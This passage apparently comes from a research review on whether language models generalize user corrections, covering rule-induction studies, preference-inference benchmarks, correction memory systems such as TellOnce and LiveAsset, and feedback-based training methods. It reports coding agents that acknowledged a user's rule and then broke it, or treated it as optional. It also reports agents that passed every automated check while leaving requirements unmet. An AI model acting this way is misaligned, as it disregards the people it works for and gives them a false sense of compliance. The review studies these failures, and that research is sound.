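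All these models are now out of date. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 the same 258 experiments as people, including some on concept learning. Newer and larger models answered more like people, but even the best model's answers explained only 59% of the variation in people's average answers on text experiments, well below the 93% agreement between two halves of the human sample. These results are averaged across topics as different as moral judgement and physical reasoning, so they can't show whether newer models narrow a category as people do.

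### Stating a rule and using it

A model can label new cases correctly without having found the rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some models learned to label objects by a logical rule about as well as people, but cautions that accuracy alone doesn't show what they learned. Several researchers have therefore asked models to state the rule as well as use it.

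In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models lists of numbers that a hidden rule had transformed. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7]. After five examples with three numbers each, GPT-4o stated the correct rule 41% of the time but transformed a new list correctly 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

That difference could simply reflect the difficulty of putting rules into words, which people often have too, but Li and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on how close the examples were to the new list. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o was right 66% of the time after five randomly chosen examples. Its accuracy rose to 84% when every number in each example was within one of the corresponding number in the new list, and fell to 49% when every number was further away. A model that had found the rule would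 not have needed nearby examples. Models also did better when the new case had the same format as the examples than when the same rule was applied in a different format. A correction made in a paragraph might likewise carry over to the next paragraph more easily than to a table.

More recent results are mixed. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) tested models on images and text and found that those stating better rules also gave more correct answers. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but weaker connection in text adventures. A model read about earlier adventurers and then had to defeat a new guardian, whose class and role determined the right weapon or sequence of steps. In the table, the first number in each pair measures how efficiently the model or person succeeded, with 1 for always succeeding at the first attempt. The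 second measures how well they stated the rule, also out of 1.

| Hidden rule | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3.1 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets the weapon's size, role sets its colour | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Class sets the size, except for one role | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 1.00 |
| Class sets an extra step, role sets when to do it | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

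The second rule has the same form as "British spelling, except in quotations". Gemini never stated it correctly but scored 0.60, whereas trying the four possible sizes in random order would score about 0.36 on average. In another task, models did best when they had seen too few examples to work out the rule. The right weapon was often one of the few they had seen, so Zheng and colleagues think the models were copying. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B often stated at least part of the third rule but almost never acted on it efficiently. The human figures come from only seven people, and the models could write no more than 512 tokens at a time, which left little room for reasoning.

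Models often state a wrong rule and then apply it correctly. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to work out a hidden change to ordinary arithmetic from examples. The rules they proposed usually reproduced the examples but seldom matched the real change. Most models did better when given the rule without examples than when given 512 examples without the rule. This suggests that the correction "use British spelling" may work far better than a long list of corrected words, at least when the category is unfamiliar or hard to infer.

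A model that has the correct rule may still misapply it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to check the numbers from left to right and answer no as soon as it found a counterexample. These instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. A model with the same weakness, if told to use British spelling, might do so for a few paragraphs but miss words in a long article.

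### Rules that models do not test

A model can also keep a wrong rule because it happens to give the right result. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a compressed version of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as it played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players have to discover. In one game, stepping on a white plus sign turns a key, and the goal opens when the key matches it. The model thought it had collected the plus sign. The goal would open under that explanation too, so reaching it didn't expose the mistake, which the model noticed only later. Similarly, a user who accepts the change to "colour" doesn't show whether the model was right about "organize".

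Aioanei and colleagues examined 50 plays in which the model failed to finish a level. It stated a possible rule in all 50, but fully tested the rule before relying on it in only 11 and partly tested it in another 25. These counts depend heavily on who judges the plays. When 32 of them were judged again, the number found to include a test rose from 8 to 21. More testing isn't necessarily better. After training, the model compared 82% of the rules it wrote as code with its record of the game, up from 18%, but it completed 55 levels instead of 141. Its replies had also become much longer, while the time limit stayed the same.

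### Newer and more capable models

Extra reasoning hasn't always helped. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on games with both ordinary rules and hidden special ones. On one special rule in chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

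The strongest models can now infer difficult rules when a task clearly asks for them. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) gave models problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a small set of sentences. The best models scored well enough for a medal. Weaker ones hedged rules that had no exceptions, for example by writing that the verb "typically" follows the subject when it always did. Models also sometimes gave an example sentence where they should have stated how the rule applied. A medal-level model should have little trouble working out a spelling pattern, but a model that receives a correction, unlike an Olympiad contestant, doesn't know that there is a rule to find.

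### From labelled lists to a correction

Most of these experiments give the model several examples and make clear that it has to extend them to new cases. A correction usually provides one example and no clear instruction to extend it. In the partial-exposure test, the label on BW shows that the first feature matters. A single correction to "color" offers no such contrast, so the model has to rely on its prior.

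Prior knowledge can also make a user's correction easier for a model to follow than the tasks in these experiments. Chan and colleagues used nonsense labels, and Li and colleagues invented their rules, so the models couldn't have known the answers in advance. But a model that reads "colour" can recognize British spelling without deriving it from examples. The experiments are therefore a better guide to unusual preferences, such as wanting "colour" but also "gray", than to standard British spelling.

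A correction also leaves the model's mistake in the context, whereas a labelled list normally shows only the right answers. A model that relies on similar text nearby may copy the mistake, as Gumaan's small models copied their failed calls.

The number game also leaves out the user's purpose, and more reasoning doesn't reliably help models infer what users leave unsaid. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a higher reasoning budget raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 1.5 percentage points, but lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and GPT-5.2-pro's by 1.0.

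Some corrections may concern qualities that models can't yet turn into usable rules. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model read the labeled texts and wrote instructions that might have produced the labels. The first model then followed those instructions on new texts, and the researchers compared the two sets of labels. They judged the instructions by their results because a model can learn the wording of a criterion without being able to apply it.

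Spangher and colleagues repeated this for 1,270 criteria with 14 models of different sizes. For 321 criteria, the models already recovered the criterion about as well as they recovered simple rules that a program can check. For 884, performance was still improving with model size. For the other 65, the trend levelled off below that standard, and even the much stronger GPT-5.6 fell short of it on every one. Many of these 65 depended on who had written the text and for whom, such as a comic persona or a community's in-jokes. Adding four labelled examples to a definition barely helped on such criteria, although earlier studies show that people agree fairly well on many of them. A model may therefore learn a usable rule from "end the joke with a surprise" but not from "this doesn't sound like us", even if the user adds a few sentences that do sound like them.

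## Whether the fault lies in understanding a correction or in acting on it

A user corrects "color" to "colour", and two paragraphs later the model writes "harbor". The model may have taken the correction to cover only that word, or it may have understood that the user wants British spelling and then slipped back into its usual spelling while describing a building. The draft looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. If the model misjudged the scope, the user needs to state it more clearly. If it understood but slipped, a clearer correction won't help much, and something has to remind the model or check its work.

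Asking the model what it understood doesn't settle the matter, because models can state one rule and use another. A better test is to give the model the rule outright and see whether the errors stop. Let A be the share of cases it gets right when it has to work out the rule, and B the share it gets right when someone supplies the rule. Its failures then split into two parts:

1 − A = (B − A) + (1 − B)

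The difference B − A is the loss from not working out the rule, and 1 − B is the loss from not following it. *RuleForge* (2026) reports both A and B for a model trained to find the rule behind a set of pictures and write a program that draws new scenes that follow it.

| Hidden rules | Scenes correct with the model's own rule (A) | Scenes correct with the true rule (B) | Lost in inferring | Lost in following |
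|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 38.7% | 79.4% | 40.7 points | 20.6 points |
| New combinations | 21.2% | 50.1% | 28.9 points | 49.9 points |

Models had more trouble inferring familiar rules than following them, but with new combinations they had more trouble following the rule. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, the prompt stated the rule, so the model's collapse on long sequences was entirely a failure to follow it.

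The two faults are harder to separate when the correction comes in a conversation. A rule placed in the prompt also reminds the model of the correction, and in RefuteBench, simply moving the user's feedback next to the request greatly improved compliance. Some of B − A may therefore come from forgetting the correction rather than misunderstanding it. Repeating the user's original words in the same position as the rule would show how much the reminder helps by itself.

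### Inferring preferences from edits and feedback

In 2024, inferring what a correction meant looked like the main difficulty. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues studied a writing assistant whose user edits its drafts without explaining why. In their framework, PRELUDE, the assistant infers a description of what the user wants before writing each draft. They measured how well it did by the number of tokens the user then had to insert, delete or replace.

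The CIPHER method has GPT-4 read each substantially edited draft and write a short description of a preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points". CIPHER stores this description with the document. When a new document arrives, it looks up the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents and uses them to write the draft. GPT-4 also played the user, whose preferences depended on the type of document, such as playful storytelling for news articles and bullet points for Wikipedia pages. The assistant didn't know the document's type. The table shows the total cost over 200 documents.

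| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Giving GPT-4 the true preference removed 86% of the editing for summaries and 94% for emails, so it could follow these preferences once it had them. But for summaries, the descriptions used by the best version of CIPHER matched the right type of document only 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Two simpler methods that inferred one preference for all documents produced summaries that needed more editing than those of an assistant that learned nothing, probably because the methods applied preferences to the wrong types of document.

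The simulation may have exaggerated the difference. When three people edited drafts written with either CIPHER's summary preferences or the true ones, the true preferences reduced editing by about half, compared with 80% in the simulation.

Later models also had trouble inferring preferences. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 histories in which a simulated user gradually corrected an assistant's answers. The preferences depended on context. One researcher, for example, wanted classical methods in papers with Dr. Chen and computational methods in papers with Dr. Park. Ten models, all now out of date, had to state the preference that applied to a new request. On average, less than 50% of what any model stated was correct, and no model recovered more than 65% of the true preference. Models that inferred preferences better also wrote more suitable answers (a correlation of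 0.764), but stronger models may simply do better at both.

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, compared repeating a user's past choice with applying the user's preference to a new kind of choice. For example, a user might book a cheap restaurant, visit a free attraction and rent a compact car. The agent then has to choose economy class for the first flight the user books through it. When the request gave no other clues, GPT-5 scored 52.7 out of 100 if the right setting had appeared repeatedly in the user's history, and 21.2 if it had never appeared.

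The lower score rose to 39.9 with a method that involved writing down a hypothesis about the user's preference and testing it against all their past choices. Inferring the preference was therefore part of the difficulty, although the remaining errors could come from wrong hypotheses or from right ones that GPT-5 didn't apply. These users made choices instead of correcting mistakes, so the agent also had no signal that anything was wrong.

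### Having a rule and breaking it

*Getting Better at Working With You* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents TellOnce, a system first released in June 2026 as TRACE. Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents follow preferences that someone has already written down. They collected about two months of one AI researcher's sessions with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent had acted against one of the researcher's corrections. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed its debug files before it stopped. The task prompts didn't mention the preferences. The table shows how often six models followed them on average.

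| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved from past corrections | 42.5% |
| All the user's rules in context | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in context | 54.0% |
| Scoped rules, checked during execution | 70.1% |

Agents given all the rules still violated 45% of the preferences, even though they only had to infer whether each rule applied. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list wasn't the main problem. Zhou and colleagues noticed that agents often acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plans, then stopped following it while finishing the code. Other agents treated the rule as optional and left the user to enforce it.

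Without the rules, agents violated 68.4% of the preferences. Having the rules in context removed about a third of those violations, and adding the checks removed more than half. But the checks also gave agents up to three more tries, which may account for some of the improvement.

This test provides little evidence about inference, because the agents never had to turn a correction into a rule. The lower rate with retrieved memories might partly reflect trouble interpreting them, but the memory system may also have failed to find the right ones. The tasks covered only preferences that had come up at least twice in the transcripts, so they probably overrepresented preferences that agents find hard to follow. All of them came from one person. The test didn't measure how often agents applied a rule where it didn't belong.

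### How TellOnce turns a correction into a rule

TellOnce uses a separate language model to process corrections, so the agent doing the work doesn't have to decide their scope. For example, if a user complains that the agent has left another log file behind, the agent doesn't have to decide whether the complaint applies only to that file or more widely.

1. The separate model decides whether the message expresses a lasting preference, applies only to the current task, or leaves it unclear when the preference should take effect. TellOnce stores only lasting preferences and holds back the unclear ones.
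2. It writes a rule that states the required behaviour, its scope and the condition that activates it. The log-file rule might apply only when the agent creates temporary files.
3. It compares the rule with those already stored. A repeated correction adds evidence to the old rule, a refinement changes the rule's conditions, and a contradiction replaces it. If the user later says "except scratch logs in /tmp", the rule gains an exception.
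4. It tries to write a check that can detect a violation, and tests the check on three to nine examples. If nothing the software can observe would reveal a violation, it writes no check.
5. In later tasks, TellOnce selects the rules that seem to apply, shows them to the agent and runs their checks. When a check fails, the agent receives the evidence and can revise its work up to three times. It can also appeal once if it thinks the check is wrong.

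*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei, similarly sorts corrections into temporary, scenario-specific and long-term ones, and stores conditions with the scenario-specific ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested the steps separately. Of 192 instructions, the separate model rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task, held back all 24 with an unclear trigger, and stored 113 of the 120 that it should have kept. It got the decision, scope and trigger all correct in 91% of cases. However, the researchers had worded each instruction to show whether it should persist and how broadly it should apply. The test therefore measures how well the model identifies scope when the wording indicates it, which a correction such as "'color' should be 'colour'" barely does.

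The later steps were less reliable. Only 8 of the 12 rules that software could check ended up with a check that passed all its test cases. As the library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules that TellOnce selected fell from 93% to 80%.

A system could also understand a correction perfectly and still enforce something else, because the scope of a check may not match the scope of the rule. In the first release, the rule "clean log files when a sub-project concludes" became a search of the agent's commands for file names ending in an underscore and at least three digits, followed by ".md", ".log" or ".txt". This check would block a command that only reads "report_2026.md" but miss a leftover "debug.log".

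The first release also includes tests on new tasks, with the rules frozen after a learning phase. Without memory, agents violated a preference on every coding task. With TRACE, they did so on 37.6% of new tasks from familiar scenarios and 2.0% of tasks from unfamiliar ones. Rules shouldn't work better in unfamiliar scenarios, and an ordinary memory system also did better there, so the unfamiliar tasks were probably easier.

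On a second set of tasks, which depended heavily on memory, the rate fell to 60.5% in familiar situations but only to 97.0% in unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to requirements that no stored rule covered. The rules transferred to new tasks involving the same preference but didn't help the agent anticipate related preferences that the user hadn't expressed.

### How LiveAsset uses the revision

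LiveAsset, published in November 2026 by Liu and colleagues, interprets corrections in which the user doesn't say what they want by comparing the output before the correction, the correction and the revised output. If a user writes only "that's spelled wrong", the revision changes "color" and "harbor", and the user then moves on, those changes are evidence of what the user meant.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a script reviewing a hair styler, then asks how the styler helps on busy mornings. The revised script explains that drying and styling in one step simplifies the routine. From the difference between the two scripts, LiveAsset infers that the user wants product features connected to daily life. The user next rejects an invented claim about time saved. LiveAsset adds a requirement to write "[My time]" where the timing is unknown, along with the reason that personal claims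 should reflect real experience. It also records that the user hasn't timed the styler.

Liu and colleagues describe each intent *j* with two functions. For a request *q* and the agent's work *y*, αⱼ(q, y) is 1 if the intent applies and βⱼ(q, y) is 1 if the work satisfies it. The agent should ensure that, for every intent,

αⱼ(q, y) = 1 ⟹ βⱼ(q, y) = 1

An agent that misunderstands a correction has the wrong α or β, but an agent can also have both right, not follow the correction, and produce work for which α is 1 and β is 0. LiveAsset approximates α with the stored reason and β with the stored requirements and facts. A checker uses all three to review each answer before the user sees it.

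In same-task replay, agents started the original request over. Agents using LiveAsset satisfied 90 to 97% of the requirements that had emerged from earlier corrections, across three benchmarks and two models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Agents with no information from the earlier conversations satisfied 11 to 38%, and those that read the full record satisfied 76 to 89%. These scores show that LiveAsset retains corrections and gets agents to follow them, but they don't measure generalization, because the user had already corrected the same request. The simulated user also based its corrections on the criteria later used to score the work.

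The transfer tests used different tasks. PAST-Bench covers office work such as sharing notes and answering helpdesk requests, and SkillEvolBench covers scheduling, document processing and coordinating software services. The table gives average scores out of 100, with GPT-6 Luna's score before the slash and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's after it.

| What the agent had | PAST-Bench | SkillEvolBench |
|---|---|---|
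| Nothing from earlier conversations | 64.1 / 60.1 | 81.5 / 82.4 |
| Full record of the corrections | 93.3 / 95.7 | 85.7 / 87.0 |
| TellOnce | 74.9 / 80.3 | 80.6 / 85.8 |
| LiveAsset | 95.6 / 86.6 | 86.1 / 88.4 |

The full record did better than TellOnce in every comparison, and better than LiveAsset on PAST-Bench with DeepSeek. These models could evidently apply much of what they needed from the original exchange to a changed task without having it turned into rules first. In one task, an agent with LiveAsset chose a note's recipients by applying the learned priority rule to the new note instead of copying the old names.

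However, the scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many corrections transferred or how often agents misapplied them. Liu and colleagues also ran TellOnce themselves, as a competitor to their own system.

### Avoiding the same mistake and avoiding its kind

A system can get better at a task it once failed without learning to avoid the same kind of mistake elsewhere. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of result for a method they call self-directed repair. When an agent fails a task, it examines what went wrong, writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour, and trains a small set of extra weights on them. It keeps these weights in a library and loads them when it fails a similar task.

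Agents retried 185 tasks that they had failed earlier, three times each. They solved 9.7% of the tasks all three times with ordinary retries and 18.9% with self-directed repair. Self-directed repair therefore fixed the same tasks more reliably, much as a model might get the facade sentence right each time it redrafts the paragraph. The experiment didn't test whether the model would also change "harbor".

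Kansal and colleagues trained 28 sets of weights to store lessons from easier research questions, then tested them on 86 harder ones. The agent solved 40.7% of the harder questions on its first attempt and 51.2% once it could use the lessons. A second attempt without the lessons would have raised the score to 43%, so most of the gain probably came from the lessons. In another test, lessons from one type of office task helped the agent solve three of the six tasks of another type that it had failed, but that is too few to conclude much.

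Even the gain on harder questions may not come from applying a correction to a whole category. Kansal and colleagues didn't test whether the new failures were the same kind of mistake as the ones that led to the lessons, and general advice about research could have helped with both. The agent also attempts every new task with its original weights and loads a lesson only after it fails, so it could make the same kind of mistake on its first attempt at every new task and still improve its final score.

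Studies of libraries of written lessons come closer to counting errors by kind. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), developers turned each accepted code-review comment into a rule, and the agent went through a checklist before submitting its work. The library grew from 5 to 18 rules, and none of the types of error the rules covered came back. But this result comes from only 11 recorded sessions. If a given type of error had one chance to appear in each session, a true rate of 24% would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none.

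### Whether outside checks count as generalization

Kansal and colleagues object that changing only an agent's prompts, tools and memory leaves "the underlying model no more capable after deployment". This is true of the weights, but a rule in the context has no effect until the model applies it to a new case, which is a form of in-context generalization. By contrast, a check that catches an error and sends the work back can improve the final answer even if the agent ignored the rule.

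On 20 research and reporting tasks, Liu and colleagues found that agents using LiveAsset met 86.0% of the requirements in their first drafts with DeepSeek and 90.2% with GPT-6 Luna. After checks that could send the work back, the figures were 92.1% and 93.3%. The agents therefore met most of the requirements before any check, although these were the same tasks on which the user had made the corrections.

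The checks mattered most when they identified a specific fault. In the same runs, first drafts failed to meet a requirement 30 times. The checker detected 19 of these failures, and the agent fixed 18 of those 19. Agents evidently could comply once the checker pointed out the fault, and most of the remaining failures were ones it had missed.

Passing a check doesn't prove that the agent understood the correction. In 19 of 40 GPT-6 Luna runs with TellOnce, the agent passed all of the system's checks but left a requirement unmet, compared with 4 of 40 with LiveAsset. If the system stores a correction to "color" as applying only to that word, the agent can pass every check and still write "harbor".

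Putting lessons into the weights doesn't remove the need for something outside them to determine when each lesson applies. In self-directed repair, a separate program selects which lesson to load by comparing task descriptions. Kansal and colleagues found that a mismatched lesson made the agent perform worse than it did with no lesson.

Liu and colleagues also ran LiveAsset without its checks while leaving the stored requirements and reasons in the context. The share of requirements met fell by 0.9 to 4.2 percentage points on reports and recommendations, and by 6.1 to 9.2 points on ordering and booking tasks. Removing the reasons had caused a larger drop in five of the six comparisons, so for these newer models, information about where a correction applied seems to have mattered at least as much as checks that enforced it.

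## Whether training improves generalization from corrections

Training could make a model better at taking corrections in three ways. After a user corrects "color" in the facade sentence, the model might get that sentence right more reliably. It might also change "harbor" and "center", which the user didn't mention. Or it might get better at using feedback of any kind, so that practice on mathematics also helps when a user corrects its code. These improvements can occur separately, so a model could learn to fix whatever a user points out, in any subject, without also changing "harbor".

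### Practice with a teacher who knows the answer

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, turned ordinary problems with checkable answers into simulated lessons.

1. A student model attempts a problem, such as a competition mathematics question.
2. If a program finds the answer wrong, a teacher model comments on it. The teacher can be a copy of the student, but it also sees private information, such as the solution or the results of hidden tests. Its instructions are to guide the student without giving the answer away.
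3. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its context, until it succeeds or runs out of turns.
4. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

Training in conversation can be compared with single-turn reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its first answer and includes no feedback. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, both kinds of training improved first attempts at mathematics by about the same amount, but the model trained in conversation did better with feedback, and its lead grew as the teacher made more comments. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also trained in conversation, nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard mathematics problems. Google has since replaced all these models.

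Klissarov and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained Flash in other subjects, again with a teacher commenting on its mistakes.

| Task | Original model | Single-turn training | Training in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Puzzles about unfamiliar languages (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

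Single-turn training made almost no difference outside mathematics, while training in conversation helped on all three tasks. About two thirds of the total gain came from the language puzzles. The model trained in conversation also beat both other models on seven of ten further tasks that had no teacher, such as Wordle and solving a maze. It scored nearly 5 points higher than the original model on average across the ten, but two of the tasks accounted for two thirds of that gain, and it was slightly worse than the original at editing code.

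### Social meta-learning

Much the same group at Google DeepMind developed a closely related method in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026). Social meta-learning is a term from psychology for learning how to learn from other people. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 mathematics problems in conversations of up to four turns, then tested it in conversations of up to ten. The model kept improving after the fourth turn, so its ability to use feedback extended beyond the three comments it could receive in a training conversation.

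One comparison model was trained on single turns, with four times as many attempts at each problem to make up for the extra text in conversations. It did about as well as the model trained on conversations on the first attempt but fell further behind with each round of feedback. Training a model to imitate successful conversations also helped less than reinforcement learning did. A stronger teacher made a large difference during testing but little during training, which suggests that a model can learn the skill from a partner no better than itself.

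The skill carried over between mathematics and programming in both directions. It also helped with requests that arrive in pieces, where earlier experiments had found that models stick to their first guesses. Training in conversation raised the success rate on mathematics problems from 62.7 to 69.9% when the details came one message at a time, but only from 92.0 to 94.1% when the problem came complete. Single-turn training raised the first rate to 63.7%.

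Training can also make a model ask more questions. Before the reinforcement learning, Cook and colleagues trained the model to imitate conversations in which they had replaced some of its wrong answers with questions. The model wrote these questions after seeing the solution, so that it would ask for useful information. On the problems that arrived in pieces, the resulting model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask for clarification, and it made far fewer premature attempts. This result suggests that developers could train coding agents, which rarely ask what a user meant, to ask more often. But the questions here concerned missing facts, and a model would still have to notice that the scope of a correction to "color" is unclear.

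Neither of these papers tests whether a correction carries over to a new item of the same kind. Each conversation deals with one problem and ends when the student solves it. A test of transfer would have to follow a corrected equation with a different one where the same mistake is likely, and check whether the student repeats it. The results in other subjects show that the student got better at using new feedback, but they don't show that it retained what it learned from earlier feedback.

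Klissarov and colleagues open with an example about the scope of a correction. A user tells two models to "be concise" after each has given a long explanation. One rewrites the explanation in a few sentences, while the other replies that it will keep its answers short from now on but rewrites nothing. They count the second response as a failure to see what the user obviously wanted. Many users would want both a shorter explanation now and shorter answers later, but a reward for solving the current problem gives the model no practice at keeping later answers short.

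### How much comes from trying again

A model that gets ten attempts at a problem will solve more problems than one that gets a single attempt, even if it ignores every comment. To measure this effect, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, compared three conditions. In the first, the student model saw its earlier attempt and tried again. In the second, it wrote feedback for itself. In the third, it received comments from whichever teacher model helped it most. Thirteen open models served as both students and teachers, and the teachers didn't see the answers in this comparison. The table gives the average gain between the first attempt and the tenth, in percentage points.

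| Task | Trying again | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Visual puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Trying again produced between 43 and 56% of the gain that students made with their best teacher. This comparison may still slightly overstate the effect of feedback, because the best of many teachers will have done well partly by luck. Good feedback still added 10 to 17 points, but researchers who didn't control for trying again could easily attribute twice as much improvement to feedback as it caused.

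The same experiments support training the student, the model that receives the feedback. When Cupiał and colleagues compared every pairing of student and teacher, the choice of student explained 77 to 96% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher explained at most 12%. A strong first attempt didn't guarantee a large gain. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more from the conversation and finished ahead.

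These were models as their developers released them, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement from training depends on feedback. The number of attempts alone can't explain the results of Klissarov and Cook, because their comparison models also had repeated attempts and a teacher. But training in conversation might mainly teach a model to stop repeating itself. In one example from Klissarov and colleagues, the original Flash gave the same wrong answer three times despite detailed comments, the last time without any reasoning. A model that varies its answers would benefit more from ten attempts whether or not it understood the comments.

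Cook and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They measured the probability the model gave the correct answer after each of the teacher's comments. It rose steadily in a model trained on successful conversations but showed no clear trend in the original model, so the comments seem to have moved the trained model towards the answer. A result from Klissarov and colleagues fits less well with the idea that the teacher's information matters most. They also trained a student to predict the teacher's comments, then had it criticize its own work without seeing the solution. The student did better this way than with a teacher that had the answer. Replacing the teacher's comments with just "that's wrong, try again" would show more directly how much the trained models use the information in them.

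Repeated attempts are less of a concern when the user is correcting a preference. A model can solve an equation by trying several answers, but a model told only to "try again" is unlikely to switch to British spelling, because it needs the information in the correction. Mathematics problems may therefore be a poor guide to how much feedback helps someone editing an article.

### Training on a single piece of feedback

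C3PO, a 2024 method from Stephan and colleagues, addresses the question of scope more directly. It trains a separate version of a model for each piece of feedback. GPT-4 first lists categories of request where the feedback might matter, then writes requests in each category that the feedback applies to and similar ones that it doesn't. A third set of unrelated requests comes from an existing collection.

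The model answers all of these without the feedback. It then revises its answers to the in-scope requests to follow the feedback, which gives pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and an old answer y⁻ to the same request x. For these pairs, C3PO uses direct preference optimization, which minimizes

L_DPO = −E log σ( log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, E is an average over the pairs and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revised answer becomes more likely, and the old answer less likely, than each was under the original model. For near misses and unrelated requests, C3PO instead rewards the model for reproducing its old answers y:

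L_SFT = −E log π(y|x)

The full objective adds these together, with weights λ₁ and λ₂ that set how strongly the model should keep its old behaviour:

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(near misses)

Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback. Their adherence score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the trained model follows the feedback than the original model does, on requests where the feedback applies. Their overgeneralization score measures how much the answers change, in either direction, on similar requests where the feedback doesn't apply and on unrelated requests, so the ideal is 0.

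| Method | Adherence | Overgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitation, plus keeping old answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO reduced overgeneralization by 70% and adherence by about a sixth. The training examples of when not to apply the feedback were essential. Preference training without them overgeneralized as much as prompting did and followed the feedback less than half as well. But a stricter constraint, which made the new model match the original's probabilities for every word on out-of-scope requests, considerably reduced adherence. The model evidently has to change somewhat on those requests too in order to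 learn the new behaviour.

Unlike the simulated lessons, this experiment tests the model on new requests inside the scope, drawn from the same categories as the training requests. It doesn't test whether a model can infer a scope, because each piece of feedback described where it applied and GPT-4 worked out the details. GPT-4 also scored most of the answers, so if it misjudged where a user would want the feedback to apply, the scores wouldn't reflect the error.

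The figures for prompting are also out of date. With a simple instruction, Gemini 3 Pro achieved a much better trade-off in tests by Yoon and colleagues than Mistral-7B did when it reasoned first. Developers may no longer need to train a current model to follow one stated rule. Training on the mix of in-scope requests and near misses would still help teach a model to judge scope in general.

### Learning from the words of the feedback

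Reinforcement learning usually reduces feedback to a number, which can't distinguish "too long" from "wrong spelling". Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, kept the words. They collected answers together with comments on them, then trained a model to produce each answer from the request and the comment. If x is the request, o the answer and c the comment, the model approximates

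π(o|x, c) ∝ π₀(o|x) · p(c|x, o)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the original model's probability for an answer as the prior and p(c|x, o) as the probability that the answer would receive that comment. To use the model, a user puts the comment they would like to be able to make, such as "correct and clear", before the request.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.7% on mathematics tests after a further round of training on its own answers, about the same as the 38.4% it reached with a standard method based on numerical scores. It had learned what the comments meant before that extra round. It got 68.5% of one set of problems right when the comment was favourable and 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74% of its answers contained code, up from 23%.

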